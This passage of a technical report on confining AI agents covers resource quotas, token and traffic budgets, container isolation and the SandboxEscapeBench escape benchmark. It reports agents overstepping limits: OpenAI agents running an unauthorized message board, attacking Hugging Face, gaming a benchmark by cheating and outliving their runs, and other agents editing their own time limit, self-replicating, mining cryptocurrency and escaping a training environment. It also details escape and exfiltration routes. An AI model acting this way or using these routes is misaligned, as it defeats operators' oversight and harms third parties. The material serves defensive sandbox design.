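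The researchers assumed a bug-free kernel and gave the hostile container no administrator rights, a filter on its system calls and every available control group. Even so, between four and six of the seven attacks worked on each service. One reduced a neighbour's disk performance to between 1% and 7% of normal on three of the services. Two attacks also worked on gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles most system calls in a separate program, because that program still used the host's shared tables for some of its work. All four companies confirmed the problems. They generally put different customers' containers in separate VMs, so the danger was mainly to customers who ran containers they didn't trust side by side on one kernel.

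Yang and colleagues think adding a controller for every such resource is impractical, because there are too many resources and the extra counting would slow the kernel. Docker's security team told them it could not impose a limit that the kernel had no mechanism to enforce.

### What later kernels changed

Developers have closed some of these gaps. Linux 5.10 removed one of the seven shared resources, a supply of random numbers that a container could drain. The second version of control groups can charge delayed disk writes to the group that produced the data. A later project summary by Gao, *Securing Containers in Multi Tenant Environment via Augmenting Linux Control Groups*, mentions several vulnerabilities in container software that the project reported and developers fixed.

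In the current kernel documentation, Heo still describes gaps of the same kind. He calls memory tracking "not completely water-tight", though it covers all the major uses. The kernel charges shared memory to only one of the groups that use it, and which one is unpredictable. It charges delayed disk writes to the right group on only five file systems, and on any other it charges them all to the root group. Even on those five, it may charge a large part of the writes to the wrong group when several groups write to the same file.

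The 2019 and 2021 experiments ran on older kernels, so a container today may not reach 200 times its limit. But the main cause was that one kernel does work for many groups at once, and containers share a kernel by design.

### Fixed limits and bursty agents

Quotas are hard to set even for agents that are not hostile. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on 144 software tasks, 33 with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash. They gave each task its own container with no limits and recorded its resource use every second.

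The agents used less than 14% of one processor core on average, partly because they spent so long waiting for the model. Memory was the scarcer resource. A container normally used about 185 megabytes, then far more for a second or two when the agent ran a test suite or installed a package. In the most extreme task, memory peaked at 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264. In typical cloud VMs, the peak is two or three times the average.

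A fixed maximum suits this pattern badly. A limit set at the peak leaves more than 90% of the memory unused nearly all the time, while with one set near the average, the kernel kills the test run or the agent itself. Past runs are a poor guide to the right limit, since peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes across tasks. One task, run three times, took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced a different solution each time. In at least 85% of tasks with either model, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row. It sometimes did so without freeing the memory from earlier attempts, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low for the fifth.

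When the kernel killed a container in this set-up, the agent lost its whole conversation with the model, because Claude Code ran inside the container. An operator who keeps the harness outside the sandbox, as AISI does, would lose only the work in progress.

Other agents need much less memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a lightweight general-purpose sandbox that needed about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at its peak, so 512 of them used only 5% of a large server's memory.

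Tight limits also affect how capable an agent appears. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups. This can exceed the gap between the leading models. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench first ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that did not change the scores. An operator who wants useful work from an agent has the same reason to set generous limits, but these also give a hostile agent more resources to use.

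Several research groups are trying to make limits more flexible. Zheng and colleagues give each command its own control group inside the agent's larger one. The agent can state in advance how much memory a command will need, and if memory runs short, the kernel slows or freezes less important commands before it kills any. They tested the kernel's part with three recorded memory traces that needed about 1,233 megabytes in total but were allowed only 1,100. Ordinary Linux killed one of the three processes, while the new controller let all three finish. *TideSand* (2026) moves a sandbox's memory elsewhere while its agent is waiting. It can also briefly delay a model's reply until the machine has room, and the agent cannot distinguish this delay from a slow model.

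These designs improve efficiency among agents that cooperate. An agent could lie about how much memory it needs, although the limit on the larger group it belongs to would still apply. The tests also provide little evidence about hostile agents, because they replay recorded actions, which do not change when a limit is reached. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system for running more sandboxes than fit in memory at once, used live agents as well as recordings, but it measured speed and failures under ordinary work.

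### Availability when the workload is hostile

Control groups reliably account for the processor time and memory that a sandbox's own processes use directly. None of the three attack studies found a way for an ordinary process to leave its control group or raise its own maximum. The failures involved crude measurement, work that other parts of the system did on a container's behalf, and resources without a controller. Crude measurement has largely been solved, but an adaptive agent could look for the other two and exploit them without a conventional software vulnerability. An operator therefore can't rely on control groups alone to keep a shared machine usable if one of the containers is hostile.

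Yang and colleagues recommend VMs where security is critical. If each agent has its own VM, the background threads and internal tables belong to the guest's kernel, so exhausting them mostly harms that agent. Some of the accounting problem remains, because software on the host still handles the guest's disk and network traffic. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research on Xen, in which VMs that sent a lot of this traffic got more than their share of processor time because a separate, shared VM processed it. Some of the Xen researchers also designed a scheduler that charged this work to the VM responsible.

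Even with perfect accounting, a machine can run out of resources if the operator has allocated more than it has. Linux allows the limits of different groups to add up to more than the total available, and operators may be tempted to do this when agents use resources in bursts. A server with 128 gigabytes of memory can hold 32 agents with a limit of 4 gigabytes each, and probably 64 if their bursts rarely coincide. But if all 64 reach their limits together, they need 256 gigabytes, even though none has exceeded its quota. This would seldom happen by chance, but agents that can exchange messages, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face, could arrange it.

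Operators can limit the damage by reserving memory for essential programs, such as the one that monitors the agents. The kernel will not take reserved memory away, even when the rest of the machine runs short. The kernel also has a single command that kills every process in a group, including any that start while the command is running. But reserving memory does not reserve space in the kernel's shared tables. In one of the local tests by Yang and colleagues, even the host's administrator could not start a new process. An administrator in that position may be unable to launch the tool that would stop the container, so the tool needs to be running beforehand, or to be on another machine that can shut this one down.

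## Whether budgets of time, tokens and traffic limit what an agent can do

Control groups limit what a sandbox uses on one machine, but an agent also depends on resources that they don't measure. Its model generates tokens, which cost money, and usually runs on other computers. The agent needs time to work and a network connection to send data. An operator can cap all of these, as well as the number of copies that run at once. How well these caps limit harm depends on how much an agent can do with a small budget, and on whether the caps apply to each run or to all runs together.

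### What extra tokens buy

AISI measured how token budgets affect hacking performance by testing seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attacked a simulated company network, which took 32 steps to complete, and a simulated industrial control system, which took seven. Performance rose log-linearly with the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI found no point at which extra tokens stopped helping.

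When an operator cuts a model's token budget, performance falls by a smaller proportion than the budget. A model that gains 59% from ten times the tokens keeps about 63% of its performance when the budget is cut by nine-tenths. Tighter budgets also hold back useful work. On public tests of software engineering, AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance by about 25%.

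A fixed token limit also becomes less restrictive as models improve. In AISI's tests on the company network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, completed 9.8. AISI also tested models on a separate set of narrower hacking tasks. With only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of these, which would take a skilled person about 12 hours. An operator who relies on a token limit has to lower it for each new model to keep the same level of protection.

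None of these tasks involved escaping from a sandbox. The designers of a simulated network build a way through it, so an agent that keeps trying always has something to find, but a real sandbox may have no flaw the agent can reach. Still, testing a sandbox with a small budget can make it look safer than it is. AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

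### More effort on tasks that nobody has solved

A larger budget also gives an agent more time to stray from its assigned task. OpenAI studied this after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string. To find the limits of its models' abilities, OpenAI gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any available in its products. It found that agents with larger reasoning budgets took part in the unauthorized message board more often.

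Longer reasoning could increase participation in at least two ways. An agent that reasons for longer may become more willing to break rules, or it may take more steps and so have more chances to come across the board. A lower cap would probably reduce participation in either case.

A task was also more than 40 times as likely to come up on the board if no OpenAI model had ever solved it. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total (198 of 898) but 93% of those that agents discussed. Earlier trouble had also started with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. In May, for example, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored online, and it tried to break into the server that supplied its software packages.

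The extra effort did not improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept going because they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the grader would also check how they had found the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

A cap on total effort is imprecise, because an agent may need as large a budget to solve a hard task as it would use on an impossible one. Limiting how long an agent can work without making progress would be more precise, as would letting it report that a task seems impossible and stop. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident to be persistent, and found that its agents rarely gave up.

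### Repeated attempts

Many operators run large numbers of agents, so even a small risk per run can add up. Suppose each run has a probability p of escaping. The probability that it does not escape is 1 − p. If n runs are independent, the probability that none of them escapes is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result when p = 0.001, a chance of one in a thousand.

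| Independent runs | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,200 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

About 1,200 agents used the message board in the OpenAI incident. To keep the total risk of an escape across that many independent runs at 1%, an operator would need an escape probability of about one in 120,000 per run. Testing could hardly establish such a low figure, because 95% confidence would require about 360,000 test runs without an escape.

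A limit on each run does not change the number of runs, n. If every run may use 10 million tokens, 1,200 runs may use 12 billion. Halving the limit might reduce p, but the operator could lose that benefit by using the saved tokens to launch more runs. To limit all the runs together, the operator has to cap their number or the total tokens they use.

The effect of a spending cap depends on how much each attempt costs. AISI describes cost per success as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $5 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escape, each escape costs $5,000 on average. A $500 cap would allow 100 runs and leave a 9.5% chance of at least one escape.

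The formula overstates the risk when the runs depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether the sandbox has a flaw. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it has one, and each run would then have a 10% chance of finding it. The average chance per run is still one in a thousand. But the chance that any of 1,200 runs escapes is only about 1%, because in the other 99% of cases there is nothing to find. If the flaw exists, about 120 of the runs will find it.

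When agents communicate, one agent's discovery raises the chance of success for all the others, so the calculation for independent runs may understate the risk.

### Pooled budgets

Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with varying budgets and intended to isolate them from one another. OpenAI concluded that a message board let agents combine work and computing power from separate evaluations. Agents on the board reached several milestones that the investigators think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The investigators also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

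In one case, the agent that had started the main board met another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent gave its notes to the second, which went on to direct work by hundreds of others. After that, limiting the first agent's budget could no longer stop its project.

Budgets also affected which agents took risks. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that performed them, so agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and therefore little to lose, and pressed them to volunteer. Some agents also left programs that would automatically send information back to the board after their own runs had ended.

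Stopping many agents at once helped reduce activity. Early on 12 July, activity fell sharply after a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that an analysis model had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed these agents before their budgets ran out. They also think activity fell partly because the attack had produced little that the agents could use.

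However, after a run ends, later agents can still use what it left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material from earlier runs and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. Even wiping the server may not be enough. OpenAI had rebuilt it on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July. The model behind these agents had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Deleting an agent's notes between runs does not remove a habit the model has learned.

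### Agents that change or exceed their limits

A budget is useful only if the agent can't change it or get more resources elsewhere. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners described the AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research that tried to change its own time limit. When some of its experiments ran too long, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit rather than make the experiments faster. The system could edit the file that contained the limit, so the limit failed Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be tamper-proof. A timer outside the sandbox would have avoided this. In another run, the system wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself until a person intervened.

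A later case involved resources that the agent already had. In *Let It Flow*, a technical report on an agent model called ROME, a team linked to Alibaba wrote that the agent had diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency, although its instructions had not asked for this. Firewall alerts during training had led the team to the activity. A quota can limit how much hardware such an agent uses, but it counts processor use the same way whether the processor is training a model or mining coins.

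Agents have also tried to get around limits set by outside services. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around request limits during an AISI test while looking for a way into a simulated network. AISI thought a possible cause of the wider incident was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

Outside services can also provide computing power that the operator's budget does not count. During the Hugging Face attack, agents ran code in a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud provider. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models that month because of the escape. A limit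 on the agent's own tokens would not have covered any tokens that the chatbot generated.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A time limit that relied on the same shutdown system would have failed too.

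IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that OpenAI's pause covered training, evaluation and use of tools. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that it was the company's second pause in three months, and that the security upgrades after the first had proved insufficient. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

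### Caps on outbound data

A cap on outbound traffic works best when the data it protects is large. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. The standard includes limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

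Anthropic called these limits preliminary and did not say how low they were. It hopes eventually to make them so low that a thief who had broken into much of its system would still struggle to get the weights out before being noticed. It said it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. To set the limits, Anthropic had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which has already helped it detect attacks.

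The following table shows how long a thief would need to transfer out different items under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, if the thief could use the whole allowance. The two middle rows use the sizes of files that OpenAI's agents took during the Hugging Face attack.

| Item | Size | Time to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A set of model weights | 1 terabyte | 100 days |
| A private file | 731 megabytes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
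| A private archive of benchmark data | 16 megabytes | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| A password | 100 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |

A hundred-day delay protects the weights only if somebody notices the theft in that time. A thief can take at most the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before the operator stops the theft. OpenAI's agents first gained unintended internet access through the package server on 26 May 2026, and the alert that led the company to uncover the full incident came 54 days later, on 19 July. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could have taken 540 gigabytes in that period, more than half of the weights in this example.

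The cap also has to apply to the environment as a whole. If 20 machines had access to the weights and could each send 10 gigabytes a day, sending the weights out would take five days instead of 100. But a total of 10 gigabytes a day may be too low for a company that serves a popular model to the public, since that holds roughly 2.5 billion tokens of plain text, at four characters per token. Environments that store weights for research or training are easier to restrict, since less data needs to leave them.

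Unusual traffic can also reveal a problem before an agent reaches any cap. Green criticises OpenAI for not acting on the message board until early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package server. OpenAI has since added alerts for unusual volumes of data on approved connections. Such alerts are less useful against an agent that sends little or splits up what it sends. On the message board, agents shared about 6,000 files by splitting each into hundreds or thousands of short entries. An alert for large single transfers would have missed this activity, but a count of all entries would have revealed it.

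### Which harms a budget bounds

Budgets are most reliable against harms that grow with use. A cap on total spending limits the operator's bill, and a time limit enforced from outside the sandbox limits how long an agent can occupy a machine or disrupt an outside service. A cap on outbound data limits the theft of large amounts of data. The operator can calculate the worst outcome under each limit in advance if the limit covers every run and the agent has no other source of the limited resource.

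That calculation is not possible for harms that take only one step, such as sending out a password, deleting a database or submitting a request that exploits a flaw in someone else's server. An agent may need many tokens to discover such a flaw, so a budget can make the first attack less likely. But a second agent that receives the method can repeat the attack using few tokens. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board, where any of the other agents could use them.

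Time limits also have to be shorter than the time an attack takes. Once OpenAI's agents could run code on one part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, they gained administrator-level access across several of its computing clusters in less than 13 hours. A limit of one day per run would have left them enough time.

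## Containers and the shared kernel

A budget can't stop a harm that takes a single step, so an operator also needs a boundary that blocks that step. For many agents that boundary is a container, which starts in a fraction of a second and needs no second operating system. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* reports that large cloud providers typically use stronger isolation, while much open-source agent software and many tools that developers run on their own computers rely on standard Docker containers. How well these containers isolate an agent depends on how the operator configured them and on whether the agent can reach a flaw in the kernel.

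### How a container is assembled

On Linux, a program called a container runtime builds a container out of several separate kernel features. The most common runtime is runc, used by Docker and most installations of Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines). Runc normally starts with full administrator rights on the host, sets up each restriction through the kernel, and then launches the program that the operator wants to confine.

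Namespaces provide the container's private view. Each one gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole system normally shares, such as the folder tree, the network connections or the list of processes. A program might be process 1 of 3 inside its container but process 48,213 among thousands on the host. The program can't open a host file or stop a host process because it has no path or process ID that refers to either.

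The runtime also restricts root, the administrator account. Linux divides root's power into 41 privileges, such as loading a driver or setting the clock, and Docker leaves a container's root with 14 of them by default. (Linux calls these privileges capabilities, but in a capability system the word means a token that grants rights to one particular object.) An operator can add a user namespace, which maps root inside the container to an ordinary user on the host. Docker doesn't do this by default, so a process that escapes as root is normally root on the host too.

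Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, blocks requests to the kernel by type. Docker's standard filter blocks about 44 of the more than 300 system calls. Seccomp can check a call's number and simple values, but not the name of the file a program is trying to open. It can therefore block programs from opening any files, which would break nearly all software, but it can't protect one particular file.

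Mandatory access rules can restrict a program even when it runs as root. With AppArmor or SELinux, the two main systems of this kind, an administrator specifies which files the program may access and which actions it may take, and the kernel enforces those rules.

| Mechanism | What it puts out of reach | What the program can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Host files, processes and connections that the operator hasn't shared | Almost every system call |
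| Reduced root privileges | Administrative actions such as loading drivers | Everything open to an ordinary user |
| System-call filter | Kernel code that few programs need | Kernel code that most programs need |
| Mandatory access rules | Sensitive files and settings, even for root | Whatever the rules allow |

Control groups add limits on processor time and memory, with the gaps in accounting that Gao and colleagues found.

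### One kernel under every restriction

The kernel keeps the namespaces' separate lists, checks root's privileges, runs the filter and applies the access rules. A process that takes control of the kernel can switch off all of these protections. The kernel is the component shared by every layer in the calculation about three layers that each fail 10% of the time.

The Linux kernel is much larger than GCOS III, which Anderson considered too big to verify. Its source code has passed 40 million lines. Most of that is driver code, and any one machine runs only a small part of it, but that part is still far too large for anyone to check in full.

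*Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a 2026 kernel flaw that a process with no special privileges could use to leave its container and become root on the host, despite the other restrictions. The flaw was in the code for local sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Standard container filters allow these sockets because so much software depends on them.

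Kernel developers fixed the flaw on 6 August. The security firm DepthFirst published a working attack on 22 September. On 23 September, 48 days after the fix, Ubuntu still listed its two most recent long-term versions as vulnerable. It had given the flaw only medium priority. Whittaker found no confirmed real-world attacks, but the attack requires permission to run code in a container, which an agent running there already has.

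### gVisor, a second kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, reduces how much of the host's kernel a container can reach. It intercepts a program's system calls and passes them to the Sentry, a replacement kernel that runs as an ordinary process on the host. The Sentry has its own code for files, memory, processes and networking, and answers most calls itself. When it needs the real kernel, it uses a few dozen types of call, and a filter blocks the rest.

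An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry controls only that restricted process and needs a second flaw to reach the host. Google also wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors behind kernel attacks. The host's kernel must still be trusted, but much less of it is exposed to attack.

gVisor runs some operations much more slowly than ordinary containers do. In 2019 Ethan Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin compared the two in *The True Cost of Containing*. In gVisor, system calls were 2.2 times slower, memory allocation 2.5 times and large downloads 2.8 times. Opening a file was 216 times slower, because a separate process had to approve each one. If a file normally takes 10 microseconds to open, a software build that opens 50,000 files would spend 108 seconds on this step instead of half a second. Google has since redesigned both file access and the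 way gVisor intercepts calls, so these figures overstate the slowdown today. Programs that mostly calculate and make few system calls were never slowed in this way.

gVisor's security record is encouraging but hard to judge, since far fewer people attack it than attack Linux. In 2020 Google reported that a kernel flaw in handling network packets, which could let a program out of an ordinary container, did not work from inside gVisor because the Sentry used its own network code. On the other hand, two of the resource-exhaustion attacks by Yang and colleagues did work. gVisor also has to forward many requests from programs that use a graphics processor to the host's driver, which brings that driver back into the attack surface.

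### Flaws in the software that builds containers

Some escapes have involved runc, the program that sets up containers, rather than the kernel. While preparing a container, runc works with host privileges on files that the container's contents can influence, so a mistake at this stage can give a program access to the host before the restrictions apply.

In 2019 researchers found that a container could overwrite runc's program file on the host, and the maintainers fixed this in the next release. In 2024 the security company Snyk disclosed that runc could fail to close its access to a host folder, which gave the container access to that folder. Version 1.1.12 fixed that flaw.

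Three more flaws followed in November 2025, all in runc's handling of special files that control the kernel. Two of them affected every known version of runc. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), written by a runc maintainer, describes the repair, which took more than 20 patches and "quite deep changes to runc". Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 contain it. Sarai had discussed the possibility of one of the attacks at conferences as future work, and was developing a broader defence when other researchers reported the attack.

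These three flaws mainly endangered people who started containers from untrusted images, the packaged files from which a runtime builds a container. An agent confined to a running container could not exploit them directly. But they could also be exploited through Dockerfiles, the recipes for building images, and coding agents often write and run Dockerfiles. An operator who lets an agent build images on the host gives it access to the runtime as well as the kernel.

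The same kind of problem has appeared in the software that connects containers to graphics processors. In September 2024 Nvidia fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit that allowed code to escape from a container, which the security company Wiz had reported. The fix was incomplete, and Nvidia issued another in early 2025. Wiz then reported a different escape flaw, which Nvidia fixed in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. AI companies can hardly avoid such toolkits, because containers need them to use the processors that run models.

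### Kernel flaws and their price

Google's bounty programme gives a rough idea of how often skilled people could break the Linux kernel before AI took over much of the search for flaws. Of the 42 submitted working kernel attacks that Google (2023) reviewed, about 60% used io_uring, an optional interface that speeds up disk and network requests. Google turned io_uring off on its own production servers, and Docker later blocked it in its default system-call filter. Blocking io_uring would therefore have stopped more than half of these attacks, at least until the attackers looked for flaws elsewhere.

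Google then renamed the kernel part of the programme kernelCTF and kept the maximum reward at $133,337. Under rules from about the end of 2023, it paid a base reward of $21,337 for the first successful attack on each new version of the kernel. It added $20,000 if the flaw was previously unknown and another $20,000 if the attack worked even when ordinary users could not create user namespaces, a restriction that presumably made attacks harder to find.

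By 2026, AI had made Linux kernel flaws much easier to find. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) counts about 2,000 for each new kernel version, released roughly every nine or ten weeks. Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* also links the surge to AI. These counts exaggerate the danger because the kernel's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security. Most of the flaws have no known attack, and many are in drivers that a container can't reach.

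Still, some of the discoveries are serious. Antipov's *18 лет в ядре Linux* (2026) reported an 18-year-old flaw in the kernel's SCTP networking code that allowed both root access and container escape. In October, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that Anthropic had used a flaw in ordinary network code to run commands as root on some servers. Ubuntu and Red Hat had not yet shipped fixes. Attackers are also exploiting kernel flaws. Arghire's *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added three to its list of flaws under attack.

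Some contests are now offered more attacks than they will buy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, a researcher named Jia Jie used AI to find a flaw in how the kernel schedules network traffic and prepared an attack for the TyphoonPwn 2026 contest. Jia Jie drew eighth place in a queue of 11, but the category closed after three winners. Similarly, Google paused its bounty for open-source software, which is separate from kernelCTF, in October because of a flood of AI submissions, according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid a record $17.1 million across its bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, even if individual payments fell.

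Easier discovery of vulnerabilities also helps defenders, as Green argued, but a published fix protects only the machines that install it. Risky Bulletin cites its writer Tom Uren's view that few companies will benefit, because most rarely apply security updates. For companies that don't install a fix, its main effect is to help attackers find the flaw.

### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, the benchmark that runs each container inside a virtual machine, is the most direct measurement of how well agents can escape containers. Rahul Marchand of the University of Oxford and colleagues at AISI published it in March 2026. In each test, the agent has a command line inside the container, usually as root, and must retrieve a short text from a file in the virtual machine. The instructions tell the agent that it is in a container and should get out, but not how. The agent has no search tool,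 and nobody monitors it or tries to stop it.

The benchmark contains 18 scenarios, each with a deliberate weakness. Four are in orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight in the runtime and its settings, and six in the kernel or the way the container shares it. An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need for it, from less than ten minutes for level 1 to up to two hours for level 5. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and broadly agreed, although any two of the three gave the same rating to only about half the scenarios.

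The researchers first tested nine models, with five runs per scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. They later added four newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens. The table shows the share of successful runs for some of these models, with the newer four at the bottom.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
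| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

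(The paper also gives 49% and 56% as overall rates for Opus 4.5. The figure here comes from its detailed results.)

Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario, less than five months after the release of Opus 4.5. Part of this progress may come from the newer models' token budget, which was 40 times larger. All four newer models did better at level 5 than at level 4, so the levels are a poor predictor of results. Level 4 has only two scenarios, both involving Kubernetes, so one awkward task can change its average a lot.

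Many of the runs in the original test cost about $1, so an agent that succeeds in two runs out of five would cost about $2.50 per escape. Google's base reward for a kernel attack was more than 8,000 times as much, but Google paid for attacks on the latest version of Linux, while the benchmark's kernel flaws date from 2016 to 2022.

Every scenario in the benchmark uses a known type of weakness with a published attack, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that every successful breakout exploited something already disclosed. The models' training data may well have included descriptions of these weaknesses. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent recognises and exploits an existing weakness, and provides little evidence about whether it could find a new one. The Trail of Bits test is more informative on that question, though it involved a single machine.

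In a further experiment, the researchers told two models which weakness each scenario contained. On hard tasks, this roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate but made little difference to GPT-5's with a full budget. So recognising the weakness was a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5, while GPT-5 struggled mainly to exploit it.

During development, the agents also found four ways around the planned weakness that the designers hadn't intended. Two used default login credentials that the designers had left in the virtual machine, and two used kernel flaws other than the ones under test. The designers removed these gaps, but they specialize in sandboxing, and an ordinary developer would probably leave more of them.

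Low scores don't always reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failed runs it stopped before it ran out of tokens. It sometimes refused or asked for proof of authorization. The paper suggests that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but an operator can't count on the next model to refuse or give up early.

The strongest models also failed differently. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs ended with the agent breaking its own sandbox, as did 47% to 65% of failed runs by the other three newer models. In a real deployment, such a crash would end the agent's work and could alert the operator. A failed attack on the shared kernel could also crash it, taking down the other containers on the machine.

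### Careless, default and hardened containers

A carelessly configured container does not stop a current agent from escaping. All six scenarios at levels 1 and 2 involve settings that give the container more access than it should have, such as full root privileges, a writable folder of host settings, or control of the Docker service itself. Such settings are common in development tools. For example, someone who wants an agent to build images may connect it to the host's Docker service, which in effect gives the agent root privileges on the host. Patches don't help, because the software is working as configured. Among the original nine models, GPT-5 and the two larger Claude models escaped in every run at these levels. Operators need only correct the settings to prevent such escapes.

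Docker's default settings avoid those mistakes, so an agent needs a flaw in the kernel or the runtime to escape. If a known flaw is present, the agent will probably find it. One level-3 scenario uses a flaw in the kernel's file cache that developers fixed in 2022, and each of the four newer models succeeded in all five runs. The security of a default container therefore depends largely on how quickly known flaws are patched. If two flaws like the one in local sockets became public each year, and each went unpatched for a separate 48 days, the container would be open to a published attack for 96 days, or about a quarter of the year. Kubernetes can be weaker than Docker's defaults because it applies no system-call filter unless an administrator or the container's configuration enables one.

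Operators can harden a container by running its programs as an ordinary user, removing the remaining root privileges, allowing fewer system calls and installing kernel updates within days. According to Sarai's advisory, a user namespace or an ordinary user account would have stopped two of the three runc flaws of 2025. For the third, Sarai advised running runc itself without root privileges, because neither AppArmor nor SELinux could block the full attack. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure.

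But user namespaces can also expose more of the kernel to attack. A program that can create its own user namespace becomes root within it and gains access to kernel code that is normally closed to ordinary users. Jia Jie's attack needed this access. *ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting before they attacked Hugging Face, treats it as an extra attack surface that testers can switch on or off. Operators can get the benefit of user namespaces without most of the risk by placing the container in one and forbidding programs inside from creating more, as Docker's standard filter already does.

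None of this would have stopped the attack on local sockets, which needed no special privileges and used calls that almost every program makes. gVisor probably would have stopped it, because the Sentry handles local sockets with its own code. No scenario in SandboxEscapeBench tests gVisor or a fully patched, hardened container, so the case for them is based on the past flaws they would have blocked. The researchers advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum for separating untrusted code, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

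## Virtual machines and hypervisors

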